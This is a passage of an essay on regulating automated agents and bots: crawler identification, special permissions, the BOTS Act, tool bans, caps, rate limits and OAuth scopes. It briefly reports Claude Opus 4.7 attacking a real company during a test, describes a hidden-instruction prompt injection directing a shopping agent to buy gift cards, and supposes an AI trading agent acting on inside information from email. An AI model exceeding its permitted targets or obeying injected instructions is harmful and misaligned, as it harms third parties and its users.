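The most serious objection to compulsory identification is that some honest visitors need to hide. Brown mentions journalists investigating a site without alerting its owner, researchers studying discrimination in prices, and lawyers collecting evidence. *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (Noble, 2026) defends crawling without disclosure as an ordinary way to collect public information. In August, EFF, where Noble works, and other civil society groups urged Hochul to reject the New York bill, arguing that it would harm free expression (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*).

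*Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) accepts that the more than 300 media representatives who lobbied for the federal bill had a legitimate grievance about AI developers' crawlers. Its main example of what the bill threatens is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that analysed over 31,000 financial disclosures by senior US officials. The investigation shows how much journalism can depend on scraping, but it is weaker evidence that scrapers need anonymity, since a reporter might have collected the same documents under the newspaper's name. A study of whether a shop charges some customers more is a better example, because a shop that recognised the researcher could show them its ordinary prices.

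One reply is that operators can be identifiable without telling the site who they are. A university or a press association could sign its members' requests and reveal a name only under a court order. The site would still have somebody answerable. But a shop under investigation could refuse everything the association signed. The anonymous scheme that Rescorla and Barnes propose would make this harder, since it doesn't tie each request to a particular sender. It would also leave the site with nobody to hold responsible, so the site's protection would have to come from limits on how much a visitor can do.

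Supporters of Web Bot Auth can also answer that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that an agent that wants to stay unidentified should not use it, and that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature. But sites can still refuse unsigned requests. If enough of them do, signing will no longer be voluntary in practice, and people with unusual browsers may lose access along with the bots.

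### Who keeps the list, and what honesty costs

Whoever keeps a widely used list of recognised bots can shut an agent out of many sites at once. Cloudflare's network carries about a fifth of the web, according to Hulea. Cloudflare also rents out a remote browser that is on its own list of signed agents, so it has a stake in how the list treats competitors. It may run the list fairly, but a rejected applicant has good reason to want evidence of that.

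The technical design allows competing registries. Under the draft standard, a site can check an agent's signature without having dealt with the agent before, and Guerreiro and colleagues define a registry as a list of URLs, which anybody could publish. A site could use several lists or make its own. Large retailers may do that, but a small shop will probably keep the setting its provider chose. Published criteria, written reasons for refusal and an independent appeal would protect applicants better than the theoretical freedom to start another list. Cloudflare does publish its directory, which at least lets outsiders see who is on it.

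Agents that declare themselves may also get worse treatment than agents that don't. Cloudflare gives its customers a score for each visitor, where 1 means almost certainly automated, and its own signed browser always gets a 1. That score is accurate, but it makes the browser easy to block. A D3 Research study, reported by eCommerceNews in August 2026, found that some websites' broad rules against bots shut out agents acting for customers along with training crawlers. Perplexity worried that Amazon would shut out its shopping agent too, and left the agent unlabelled.

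A single shop can reasonably use labels to refuse bots, since identifying a bot doesn't entitle it to access. As a general policy, this defeats itself, because developers will learn to make their bots imitate Chrome unless sites offer something in return for a label, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher request limit.

Section 1752 of the New York bill places duties only on the crawler. Legislators could pair a duty to identify with a rule that sites may not treat an agent worse merely for identifying itself, while leaving sites free to act on excessive traffic or past abuse. Amazon would presumably object to losing its discretion. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a site that blocked a rival's agent could say it was worried about traffic, and a court would then have to work out the site's real purpose.

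## Approval to do what others may not

A site that recognises an agent may still turn it away. Some rules go beyond identification and allow certain people to do what the law or a private company forbids everyone else to do, even when the act looks the same whoever does it.

Permission to do what others may not can depend on the actor's status, such as being a university researcher, or on conduct, such as offering to buy shares as well as sell them. It can also depend on a commitment the actor made before learning anything that would have made the act wrong. Most real schemes combine these conditions.

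| Permission | Who decides | When | How an actor loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shares short without first finding them | The dealer, subject to regulators' checks | At each sale | It stops making a genuine market in that share |
| Seeing an online platform's internal data | A national regulator | Before access | The regulator finds that the researcher no longer qualifies |
| Probing computers for security flaws without facing US federal charges | Prosecutors | Afterwards | The tester acts in bad faith, for example by demanding money |
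| Using an AI model with fewer limits on security work | The model's developer | Before access | The developer withdraws it |
| Selling shares while holding inside information | A court, if a case gets that far | Afterwards, from an earlier plan | The insider departs from the plan or acts in bad faith |

### Market makers who sell short

A short seller sells shares it doesn't own, usually hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Before a US broker makes or accepts a short sale, it must borrow the shares, arrange to borrow them, or have reasonable grounds to expect it can get them in time for delivery. It must also keep a record of this. This rule, which traders call the "locate" requirement, discourages people from selling shares they never deliver.

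Market makers don't have to locate shares before selling short if they are genuinely making a market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Amendments to Regulation SHO* (2008) explains that they may have to fill customers' orders in a fast-moving market without waiting to locate shares.

The firm decides for itself whether it qualifies, without anyone approving each sale, and must be able to prove later that it qualified. It must be making a market in that particular share when it sells, so it can qualify for one share and not another on the same afternoon. *Regulation SHO*, from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, warns that being a market maker on an exchange's books isn't enough.

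The SEC looks for a firm that risks its own capital, buys and sells in roughly comparable amounts, and publicly quotes both buying and selling prices near the market price. It doubts a firm that quotes close to the best selling price but not the best buying price, or that keeps selling short at prices away from its own quotes. Selling into a falling market doesn't count against a firm, since a real market maker has to do that too.

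Regulators can check most of this in trading records, without working out what the firm intended. But firms can still appear to meet the requirements without really doing so. FINRA has found some that always quoted as far from the market price as the rules allow, where few people would trade with them, and others that quoted near the market price only when they already held an order.

A market maker can also lend its exemption to somebody else. Suppose a client wants to bet against a share but can't find any to borrow. The market maker sells the client the shares short, together with options that gain value if the price falls. The client then sells the shares as an ordinary owner and keeps the options, which leaves it with the bet that the locate requirement would have blocked. The SEC describes this as renting the exemption and doesn't accept it as market making. The arrangement fails the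 SEC's test of market risk because the market maker's short sale and its side of the options cancel out.

The SEC can bring a case against a firm that abuses the exception. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges for Short Sale Locate Requirement Violations* describes a settlement with a firm that claimed the exception for trades on its own platform. The SEC found that the firm took no market risk there, didn't buy and sell in comparable amounts, and didn't post the necessary quotes.

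Options market makers were once allowed to leave certain short sales undelivered indefinitely if the sales hedged older options positions. The SEC worried that investors who couldn't locate shares to short were buying options instead, leaving the market maker to sell the shares short and not deliver them. In 2008 it abolished the privilege for all market makers, including honest ones.

The locate exception does little harm to honest outsiders. A fund that offers to buy and sell all day but isn't a securities dealer must have its broker find the shares first, and may miss a trade as a result. Outsiders can lose much more when the permission concerns information that only one company holds.

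### Researchers who study platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to access data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It offers two routes, both only for research on "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

The vetted route covers data that the public can't see, such as records of how a platform ranks posts. The national regulator where the platform is based decides each application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and explain why they need it. They must also publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. If a researcher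 stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can end the access after hearing the researcher's side.

The other route covers data that is already public, and no regulator vets the researchers. Researchers at charities can use it as well as those at universities, though they must still meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and need. They apply directly to the platform, which makes the first decision on whether they qualify, even if it doesn't want to be studied.

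On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, according to PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). One of the three grounds was researchers' access to data. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's terms barred independent collection of public information, including by scraping, and that its official procedure added further hurdles. X had relied on a similar ban when it sued Bright Data in California, but in the EU a platform can't use its contract to take away access that the Act gives to qualifying researchers.

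The Commission also objected to X's blue tick. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. Other users could therefore infer little from the tick except that the holder had paid.

X had 90 working days to fix researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). In January 2026, Republicans on a US House committee published the decision and presented it as censorship. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe this as part of a years-long campaign against EU digital rules. "Censorship" is a poor description of the part of the decision on researchers' access, which would let more people study what users post on X.

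If an approved researcher passes the data to a political campaign, the regulator can stop further access but can't undo the disclosure. Data security checks before release therefore matter more than the power to withdraw approval.

Some harmless outsiders don't qualify. A linguist studying slang isn't researching a systemic risk, and a reporter at a commercial newspaper may not count as independent. The Act covers Amazon's store because of its size, so a university team that suspected unfair pricing could apply for the store's internal records. A freelance programmer with the same suspicion would have to collect prices from outside and risk a dispute with Amazon over its terms.

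### Security testers

Someone who tests a website for security flaws may send it exactly what a criminal would. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make people safer.

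This policy requires no licence or employer, so a teenager can qualify as easily as a security company. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out good-faith research and intended to do so. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owners doesn't qualify, even if the tester calls it research. According to Legal News (2022), prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the specialists' advice.

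Those checks should protect an honest tester from a prosecutor who doesn't understand the work. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy doesn't affect civil claims, so the company whose flaw the tester found can still sue. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the department can change it without Congress's approval.

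A defence written into a statute gives testers more legal security, and Portugal added one to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Testers must report a flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and may not seek any profit beyond normal professional pay. They may not use phishing, malware or attacks that overload a service, and they have ten days after the flaw is fixed to delete any data they obtained. A court can check most of these conditions from emails and server logs. The duty to report is particularly useful because a criminal who wants to exploit a flaw has good reason to keep it secret. However, it could also exclude an honest amateur who waits a month to report one.

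### Verified access to AI models

Prosecutors can wait to see what a tester does with a flaw, but an AI developer has to decide whether to help find it before knowing how it will be used. A request to find weaknesses in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief. Refusing all such requests would leave flaws unrepaired, but granting them all would help thieves.

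OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a scheme that grants access based partly on the user's status. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals go through an automated identity check and that organisations could at first join through a limited partnership arrangement. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who show that they work in cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June the company made GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted security companies and researchers can use, more capable and more permissive.

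Approved defenders meet fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware or take a compiled program apart to see how it works. Even at the highest level of approval, OpenAI still blocks some requests, including help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. Enforcing the limit on exploiting other people's systems requires knowing whose system it is, which Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong when it attacked a real company during a test.

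Approval also makes an account worth stealing. Under *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection since 1 June 2026. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI may also limit uses it can't see, especially where it has agreed to keep none of a customer's data. Otherwise, it would have to rely indefinitely on its first check of a user, because it would have no record of what they did after approval.

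The scheme would still have trouble stopping a security firm's employee who finds a flaw in a client's software and secretly sells it, because the employee's requests would be the ones the job requires and the sale would happen elsewhere. A verified name would help the police afterwards. A self-taught researcher who can't or won't prove their identity gets the standard model, which refuses more requests. They can still do the research, but more slowly than a verified competitor.

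### Insiders who decide in advance

Executives often hold a lot of their company's stock and regularly know things about the company that the public doesn't. US law forbids them to trade while aware of material nonpublic information, meaning undisclosed facts that would matter to investors. An executive who nearly always has such information would have few chances to sell.

Since 2000, the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 has offered executives a defence against insider trading claims. An executive who adopts a trading plan while unaware of any inside information can trade under it even if they learn some later. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, allows the plan to fix the amount, price and date of trades, or to include a formula or computer program that works them out. The executive can instead leave the trades to someone who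 doesn't have the information, keeping no influence over them.

Two executives may sell shares on the same morning, both knowing that terrible results are due that evening. Only one may be breaking the law if the other arranged the sale in a document written months earlier.

The original rule didn't require insiders to wait between adopting a trading plan and trading. The SEC observed in *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) that some insiders traded on the day they adopted a plan, and that outsiders find it hard to tell whether an insider had inside information at that point. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis found that about a fifth of insiders' sales came within 60 days of adopting a plan. The sellers made $500 million more than they would have by waiting three months, according to *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025).

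Insiders could also adopt several plans and cancel the ones they later regret. Suppose an executive with no inside information adopts one plan to sell 10,000 shares in April and another to sell 10,000 in July. In March she learns that the results due in May will be excellent, so she cancels the April sale and keeps the July one. If she learned they would be dreadful, she would do the opposite. Either way, she trades on inside information, even though she adopted the remaining plan honestly.

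Terren Peizer, who ran the healthcare company Ontrak, sold more than 600,000 of its shares through a trading plan. The SEC alleged that he had set up the plan knowing that Ontrak's largest customer was unhappy, according to Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026). His lawyers replied that he had disclosed his plans to the company and that its compliance officer had approved them, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The jury still convicted him. The defence requires that the insider didn't have the information when he adopted the plan, and a company's approval can't replace that requirement.

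A judge sentenced Peizer to 42 months in prison in 2025, but the President pardoned him in January 2026. The SEC dropped its case in August, saying the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position in other cases (Dunshee, 2026, *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*). Dunshee thinks the same facts are unlikely to recur, because directors and officers now have to wait before trading under a new plan.

### What the waiting period changed

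Under the 2022 amendments, a director or officer can't trade until 90 days after adopting a plan or two business days after the company reports its results for that quarter, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. If an executive adopted a plan on 10 January 2026 and the company filed its first-quarter results on 4 May, she could not sell until 6 May, 116 days later. By then, most of what she knew in January is likely to be public or out of date. The rule still requires her to have had no inside information in January and to certify this in writing, but the delay reduces what she could gain by lying.

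The SEC also banned most overlapping plans and limited insiders to one single-trade plan a year. Changing a plan's amount, price or timing counts as starting a new plan, so the insider must wait again before trading. Companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt or end plans.

Kim and colleagues found that sales within 90 days of adopting a plan fell from 31.1% of plan sales to 1.7%. This shows that insiders obeyed the delay, but even dishonest insiders would do that. Better evidence of reduced abuse is that share prices became less likely to fall after plan sales, and insiders became less likely to sell through plans just before disappointing results. The likely abusers didn't simply move their trades elsewhere, though they continued to trade opportunistically outside plans. Share prices at the most affected companies also became somewhat less efficient, perhaps because insiders'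 sales had been revealing information to the market.

In *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025) studied 158,000 sales by executives. They found that sales using the old loopholes had been unusually profitable, but that closing the loopholes did not reduce executives' abnormal returns. They suggest that many executives had already been policing themselves, and that others shifted their opportunistic trades to ones the new rule only just allows. The two studies agree that the rule changed when insiders trade but disagree about whether it made insider trading less profitable overall, so it would be premature to call the reform a success on that measure.

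The consultancy CRA, summarizing the study by Kim and colleagues, reports that sales now cluster just after the 90-day line. An honest executive who needs cash would sell then, and so would a dishonest one whose secret is still worth something. The two sales still look the same, but the waiting period delays them until there is usually less to gain from a secret. Secrets will last longer if companies report less often. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, and the law firm SRFC expects this could mean longer waits for directors.

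An executive who learns good news can still cancel a plan to sell her shares without breaking the ban on insider trading, because she hasn't bought or sold anything. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after insiders cancelled their plans. The company discloses the cancellation only in its next quarterly or annual report, and the researchers suggest that faster disclosure might deter such cancellations.

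The waiting period is hardest on an executive with a sudden medical bill. If she has no inside information, she can sell without a plan, though she may have to defend the sale later. If she has some, she can neither sell nor adopt a valid plan. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted for the amendments but regretted the lack of an exemption for financial hardship, according to BCLP's *SEC adopts big changes to Rule 10b5-1 plan requirements*. An exemption would help the executive, but someone would have to judge whether each emergency was real, and an insider who knew of bad news would have a strong incentive to claim one.

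### Where an earlier commitment helps

A trading plan can clear an insider because insider trading involves using a particular piece of information, and a decision made before the insider had that information can't have used it. This reasoning doesn't work when the plan was made with a bad purpose already in mind. Michael Coscia's software also fixed in advance how he would trade, and its design helped convict him. A reseller could sincerely commit to buying forty consoles when they went on sale a month later, but that commitment wouldn't help the retailer.

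The rule permits a plan in the form of a computer program, so an executive might consider having an AI agent sell her shares. A program with fixed instructions would easily qualify. But an agent that could choose when to sell and read her email might learn of the bad results and sell before they came out. The rule requires that any other "person" who influences the trades be unaware of inside information, but it was not written with such software in mind. The safest course would be to cut the agent off from the executive and the company's information before it makes any choices.

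## Rules that limit tools and capabilities

Capability-based rules avoid the need to work out later what information a person or program had. For example, an AI agent that cannot open an executive's email cannot trade on bad news in it. Some of these rules forbid people to defeat a barrier, or to make and sell tools for defeating it. Others set a limit for everyone, such as four tickets per account or ten requests a second. Ticket sales in the United States depend on both kinds, because sellers set the limits and federal law forbids people to bypass them.

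### The BOTS Act

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in December 2016, after resellers used software to buy up seats for popular events. The House of Representatives had first passed a version aimed at the software itself. That bill, US Congress' *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), would have banned selling or using certain programs that bypass ticket sellers' controls.

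The final law, in the US Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices relating to circumvention of ticket access*, bans an act instead. It prohibits circumventing a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or rules on the order of buying. It also prohibits the sale of tickets obtained this way by anyone who took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The law makes exceptions for investigating violations and for security research. It covers only events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it would not help a shop selling games consoles.

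The BOTS Act mentions bots only in its short title, and it applies whether or not the buyer plans to resell. The UK's 2018 regulations on ticket limits are narrower, since they apply only to people who use software to exceed a limit for financial gain. A fan who exceeds the limit to take five children to a concert commits no offence under the UK regulations but might violate the BOTS Act, though US regulators have pursued brokers.

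The American rule could also catch an AI agent that stays within the ticket limit. If a fan's agent buys two tickets but solves a CAPTCHA to do so, it may have defeated a control that protects the order of the queue. A pending US Senate bill, S. 196, would add an express ban on automated buying that circumvents a site's posted order rules. The ban would include, but not be limited to, software that defeats access controls.

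### FTC v. Key Investment Group

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, brought the first BOTS Act cases with the Justice Department in 2021. In August 2025 it sued the Maryland ticket broker Key Investment Group, related companies and three executives.

The FTC alleges that the broker used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, according to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). The FTC says some were under invented names and some were bought from strangers. It also alleges that the broker used thousands of card numbers, disguised its IP addresses, and kept "SIM boxes", which hold many phone SIM cards, to receive the codes Ticketmaster texts to buyers.

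For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, the broker allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts, an average of 5.6 each, so every account could have obeyed the limit. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, it allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts, an average of 5.5 each, so some accounts must have exceeded the limit. The overall total is less clear, because the FTC's announcement lists at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year, while the court's summary of the complaint lists more than 107,265 over 14 months.

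Key Investment Group's main defence is that it did not use bots. In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), it argued that Congress had always meant the Act to apply to people who use bots. According to Pollstar, it said that human users had bought the tickets with the help of digital tools.

On 28 April 2026 Chief Judge George Russell rejected that defence and refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Act applies to "any person" and that people working together can do the same harm as a bot. Two senators, one of whom had drafted the law, told him that they had never understood it to cover only bots. Legislators' memories ten years later are weak evidence of what Congress meant, but Russell thought the text was clear without them.

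The broker also argued that Ticketmaster knew about its methods and encouraged them. Russell replied that the Act applies no matter how vigorously a seller enforces its limits. He left open whether Ticketmaster had condoned the purchases, which could still matter because a broker may not be circumventing a control if the control's owner allows the purchases.

The FTC has made a similar accusation against Ticketmaster, alleging that the company ignored brokers' fake accounts, gave brokers software to manage their stock, and collected fees on both the original sale and the resale. A judge let that case proceed in September 2026, according to *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026). Ticketmaster replies that it does enforce its limits and isn't liable for what brokers do. The FTC can argue without contradicting itself that Ticketmaster's controls were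 real but badly enforced, though its evidence against the company may help the broker.

Russell's ruling settles what the Act covers at this stage, not whether the allegations are true. He also rejected the argument that the Act is too vague to apply to people who don't use bots. The broker has raised constitutional objections in a separate lawsuit, in which Key Investment Group (2025) called the FTC's reading "strained". A Maryland judge let that suit continue on the same day (Koenig 2026, *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case*). By 11 May the FTC had asked him to reconsider (Koenig 2026, *FTC Says BOTS Act Case Judge Overlooked Its Dismissal Arg*).

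The FTC accused another ticket broker, Elite Events, of employing hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets. They allegedly used 75 accounts to get 277 tickets to a Metallica concert. In a 2026 settlement, the firm and its owners accepted a penalty of $10.7 million, of which they will pay $300,000 because they can't afford the rest. They may now pay for tickets only with cards in the two owners' names. Bank records are enough to check whether they comply, whereas a ban on "evading limits" would renew the dispute over what counts as evasion.

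In October 2026 the government sued REPS & Co., a much larger broker. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports allegations that the company had bought 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and kept an "Error Bible" to help staff get past Ticketmaster's restrictions. If the allegations are true, one of the biggest operations flourished when the Act was more than five years old. Russell reads the Act's wording as covering all of this, so its weakness seems to have been enforcement.

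### Banning the tools

A ban on tools lets regulators pursue a few sellers instead of thousands of users, but it is hard to define the banned tools without including useful ones.

Section 1201 of US copyright law, the part of the DMCA behind Reddit's circumvention claims, also forbids people to make, import, sell or otherwise provide tools for breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

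1. Its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a lock.
2. It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
3. The seller markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with somebody who does.

Under the marketing test, two identical programs can have different legal status because one seller advertised "copy any film" and the other advertised backups. The design test depends on why the maker built the tool. Only the commercial-use test can be applied largely without considering anyone's purpose, and it requires evidence of what customers do.

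None of the tests depends on whether the customer will infringe copyright. In 2000 film studios sued the publishers of DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. Its defenders said that programmers had written it so that people could watch their own discs on Linux computers. The trial judge held that this motive didn't matter, because the program's function was to break the lock, and an appeals court upheld the order against publishing it. The Librarian of Congress can allow people to break certain locks for particular purposes, but that permission doesn't extend to selling them a tool, so they may have to make their own.

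British and German laws on hacking tools give more weight to the purposes of the people involved:

| Law | What it forbids | What decides the case of a tool with good and bad uses |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright law, section 1201 | Making or providing tools that break copyright locks | The tool's design, its other commercial uses, or its marketing |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining articles for computer crime | The person's intent, or a supplier's belief that criminal use is likely |
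| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Preparing a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program meant for it | The purpose for which someone wrote or altered the program, and the accused person's own intent |

Rules that limit tools are hard to write because administrators and attackers often use the same ones. A network scanner, for example, sends messages to a computer to discover which services will answer. Administrators use it to find services they left exposed by mistake, and attackers use it to find the same services. Banning every program that could help an attacker would take scanners away from administrators. If a rule banned only programs with no legitimate use, it would cover almost nothing, because a program's author can nearly always think of a legitimate use.

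The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention covers devices designed or adapted "primarily" for crime, and it also requires criminal intent. Its drafters rejected both a narrower rule, limited to devices made exclusively for crime, and a broader one that included all devices. The design test excludes some tools, but many cases still depend on the accused person's purpose.

Germany's constitutional court ruled similarly in 2009, when the head of a security company, a university teacher and a Linux user challenged section 202c. The court dismissed their complaints because the law did not threaten their work. It held that a program is illegal only if someone wrote or altered it for use in crime, not merely because it is suitable for crime, and that this purpose must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising. People who obtain real malware for authorised testing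 also don't break the law, because they are not preparing a crime.

Security researchers worried about the British offence of supplying a tool "likely" to be used for crime, because the developer of a popular scanner knows that some users will be criminals. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the tool has many legitimate users and whether people can buy it through ordinary channels. These criteria protect established products better than new tools with few users.

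Some tools used by ticket brokers also have legitimate uses. Elite Events allegedly used browsers that keep several sessions separate, which other people use to stay signed in to work and personal accounts at the same time. The settlement forbids the firm from using them to evade ticket limits. A general ban on such browsers would be simpler to enforce, but it would inconvenience many people who use them for other purposes.

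### Purchase caps

A rule that limits quantity doesn't have to define which tools are bad, but it can restrict legitimate users while abusers get around it. If a concert has a limit of four tickets per account, a household of five that shares an account can't all go, while a broker with 100 accounts can buy 400 tickets.

Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. At two tickets per account, three of the five stay at home, while the broker can still buy 200, or 400 again after acquiring another 100 accounts. A buyer can get at most the cap multiplied by the number of accounts they control. A per-account cap therefore limits each person's purchases only if the seller can tell which accounts belong to the same person, and lowering it mainly restricts people with just one account.

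Ticketmaster tries to count people indirectly by checking for distinct cards, phone numbers and IP addresses. Brokers can buy all of these, as well as extra accounts, so the checks mostly determine how much a broker must pay to pose as each additional person. The Glastonbury festival counts people more directly by printing the holder's registered photograph on the ticket. Staff can compare the photograph with the holder's face, which makes resale much harder but also makes it harder for a buyer who falls ill to give the ticket to a friend.

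If a cap works, it spreads scarce goods among more buyers, but someone who honestly buys four tickets can still resell them at a profit. A seller also may not want to count each buyer's purchases accurately, because counting costs money and turns buyers away. A seller that earns fees on resale may even gain from counting badly, as the FTC alleges Ticketmaster did.

### Rate limits

Websites often enforce rate limits with a token bucket. The server gives each visitor a bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the server tells the visitor to try again later. A visitor can therefore make at most *b + rt* requests in any *t* seconds.

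A bucket of 20 requests that refills at two per second allows at most 140 requests in a minute. A shopper's agent, which loads a page every few seconds, would never reach that limit. A price-comparison service that wanted 10,000 product pages would need about 83 minutes. The limit protects the server from overload, and it slows people who read in bulk, including researchers, without refusing them. It has no effect on a reseller who needs a dozen requests to buy one console.

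The limit applies per visitor, so the site again has the problem of counting visitors. A scraper that spreads its work over 1,000 IP addresses starts with 20,000 tokens and can take all 10,000 pages at once, while people who share an address must share a bucket. A limit on the site's total traffic protects the server without counting visitors, but one heavy user can use up the allowance and block everyone else.

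### Limits on orders

Stock exchanges can identify the firm that sent each order, so they can apply ceilings more reliably. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must automatically check orders and block any that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Before the rule, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without these checks.

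In August 2012, a faulty update made Knight Capital's trading software send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

A check on order size limits the damage from an oversized order, whether the cause is a typing error, a bad update or a reckless AI agent. Brokers pay for the systems, and their fastest customers lose a little speed. But the checks would do little to stop a trader from spoofing with orders of ordinary size.

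European rules also limit how many orders a firm may send for each trade it makes. For each member and each security, exchanges must divide the number of orders by the number of trades and subtract one, so a firm that sends 100 orders and makes two trades has a ratio of 49. Exchanges also calculate the ratio using volumes, and each exchange chooses the maximum it allows.

This ceiling limits message traffic effectively, which matters because heavy traffic can strain an exchange's systems, but it is poor at identifying manipulators. Michael Coscia placed 31,596 orders on the London exchange, and roughly 3,650 of them traded, mostly small ones. If each of those produced one trade, his ratio by number was about 8. An honest high-frequency firm that cancels 98% of its orders has a ratio of 49, so a maximum of 20 would have stopped the honest firm and allowed Coscia to continue. Coscia's ratio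 would be higher if calculated by volume, because his large orders would count for more, but the honest firm would still need a generous limit.

In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began to bill firms partly by the number of messages they sent. The economists Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by 30% and the bid-ask spread rose by 9%. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, so a wider one raises costs for anyone who trades immediately. Market makers who update their prices less often risk trading at outdated ones, so they protect themselves by quoting less generous prices.

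Milan's exchange introduced a fee on high order-to-trade ratios in the same month. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that liquidity worsened, with traders offering fewer shares near the best price. Oslo's exchange followed in September with a fee for firms that sent more than 70 orders per trade over a month, but it didn't count orders that stayed in the market for over a second. Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found that spreads, depth and volatility didn't worsen there.

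The most likely explanation for the difference is that Oslo's exemption spared most useful quoting, though its fee may have been too mild to matter. The studies agree that a crude charge on messages can cost ordinary investors money. They measured market quality rather than the amount of manipulation, so they can't show whether Canadian or Italian investors got anything in return.

### Narrow permissions for agents

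Users can also limit what their own agents can do. An agent that has its user's password can do nearly everything the user can. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, lets a service issue the agent a token instead, which works only for listed actions and can expire within minutes. A 2023 extension allows the token to specify details such as a payment's amount and recipient.

Suppose a user wants to buy a console and gives an agent permission to pay one named retailer up to $550 before midnight. The agent then opens a web page with hidden instructions to buy $2,000 of gift cards from another shop. The agent may try to follow them, but the payment service will reject the purchase. Nobody has to decide whether the agent was careless or deceived, and the user can't lose more than $550.

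The user has to foresee what the task requires. If delivery brings the price to $560, over the user's limit, the agent must ask for approval. People who receive too many of these requests tend to approve them without reading, and some may tire of them and grant a broad permission that protects very little.

These permissions protect the user from the agent, but they don't protect the retailer from a user such as a reseller, who would willingly authorise forty purchases. The retailer would have to issue its own permissions, such as one that lets an agent read prices but not check out, and it would still have to count the people behind the purchases.

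### Punishing harmless acts

Ceilings and tool bans catch people who do no harm, such as a parent who uses a friend's account to buy a fifth ticket. Legal philosophers discuss such rules as "proxy crimes". Bystranowski and Mungan (2022) write in *Proxy Crimes* that the term loosely refers to conduct that the law punishes only to target other, harmful conduct. *Uncertainty and Condemnation*, an experimental study of what lay people and experts think punishment is for, uses a definition in which the conduct itself is at most marginally wrong.

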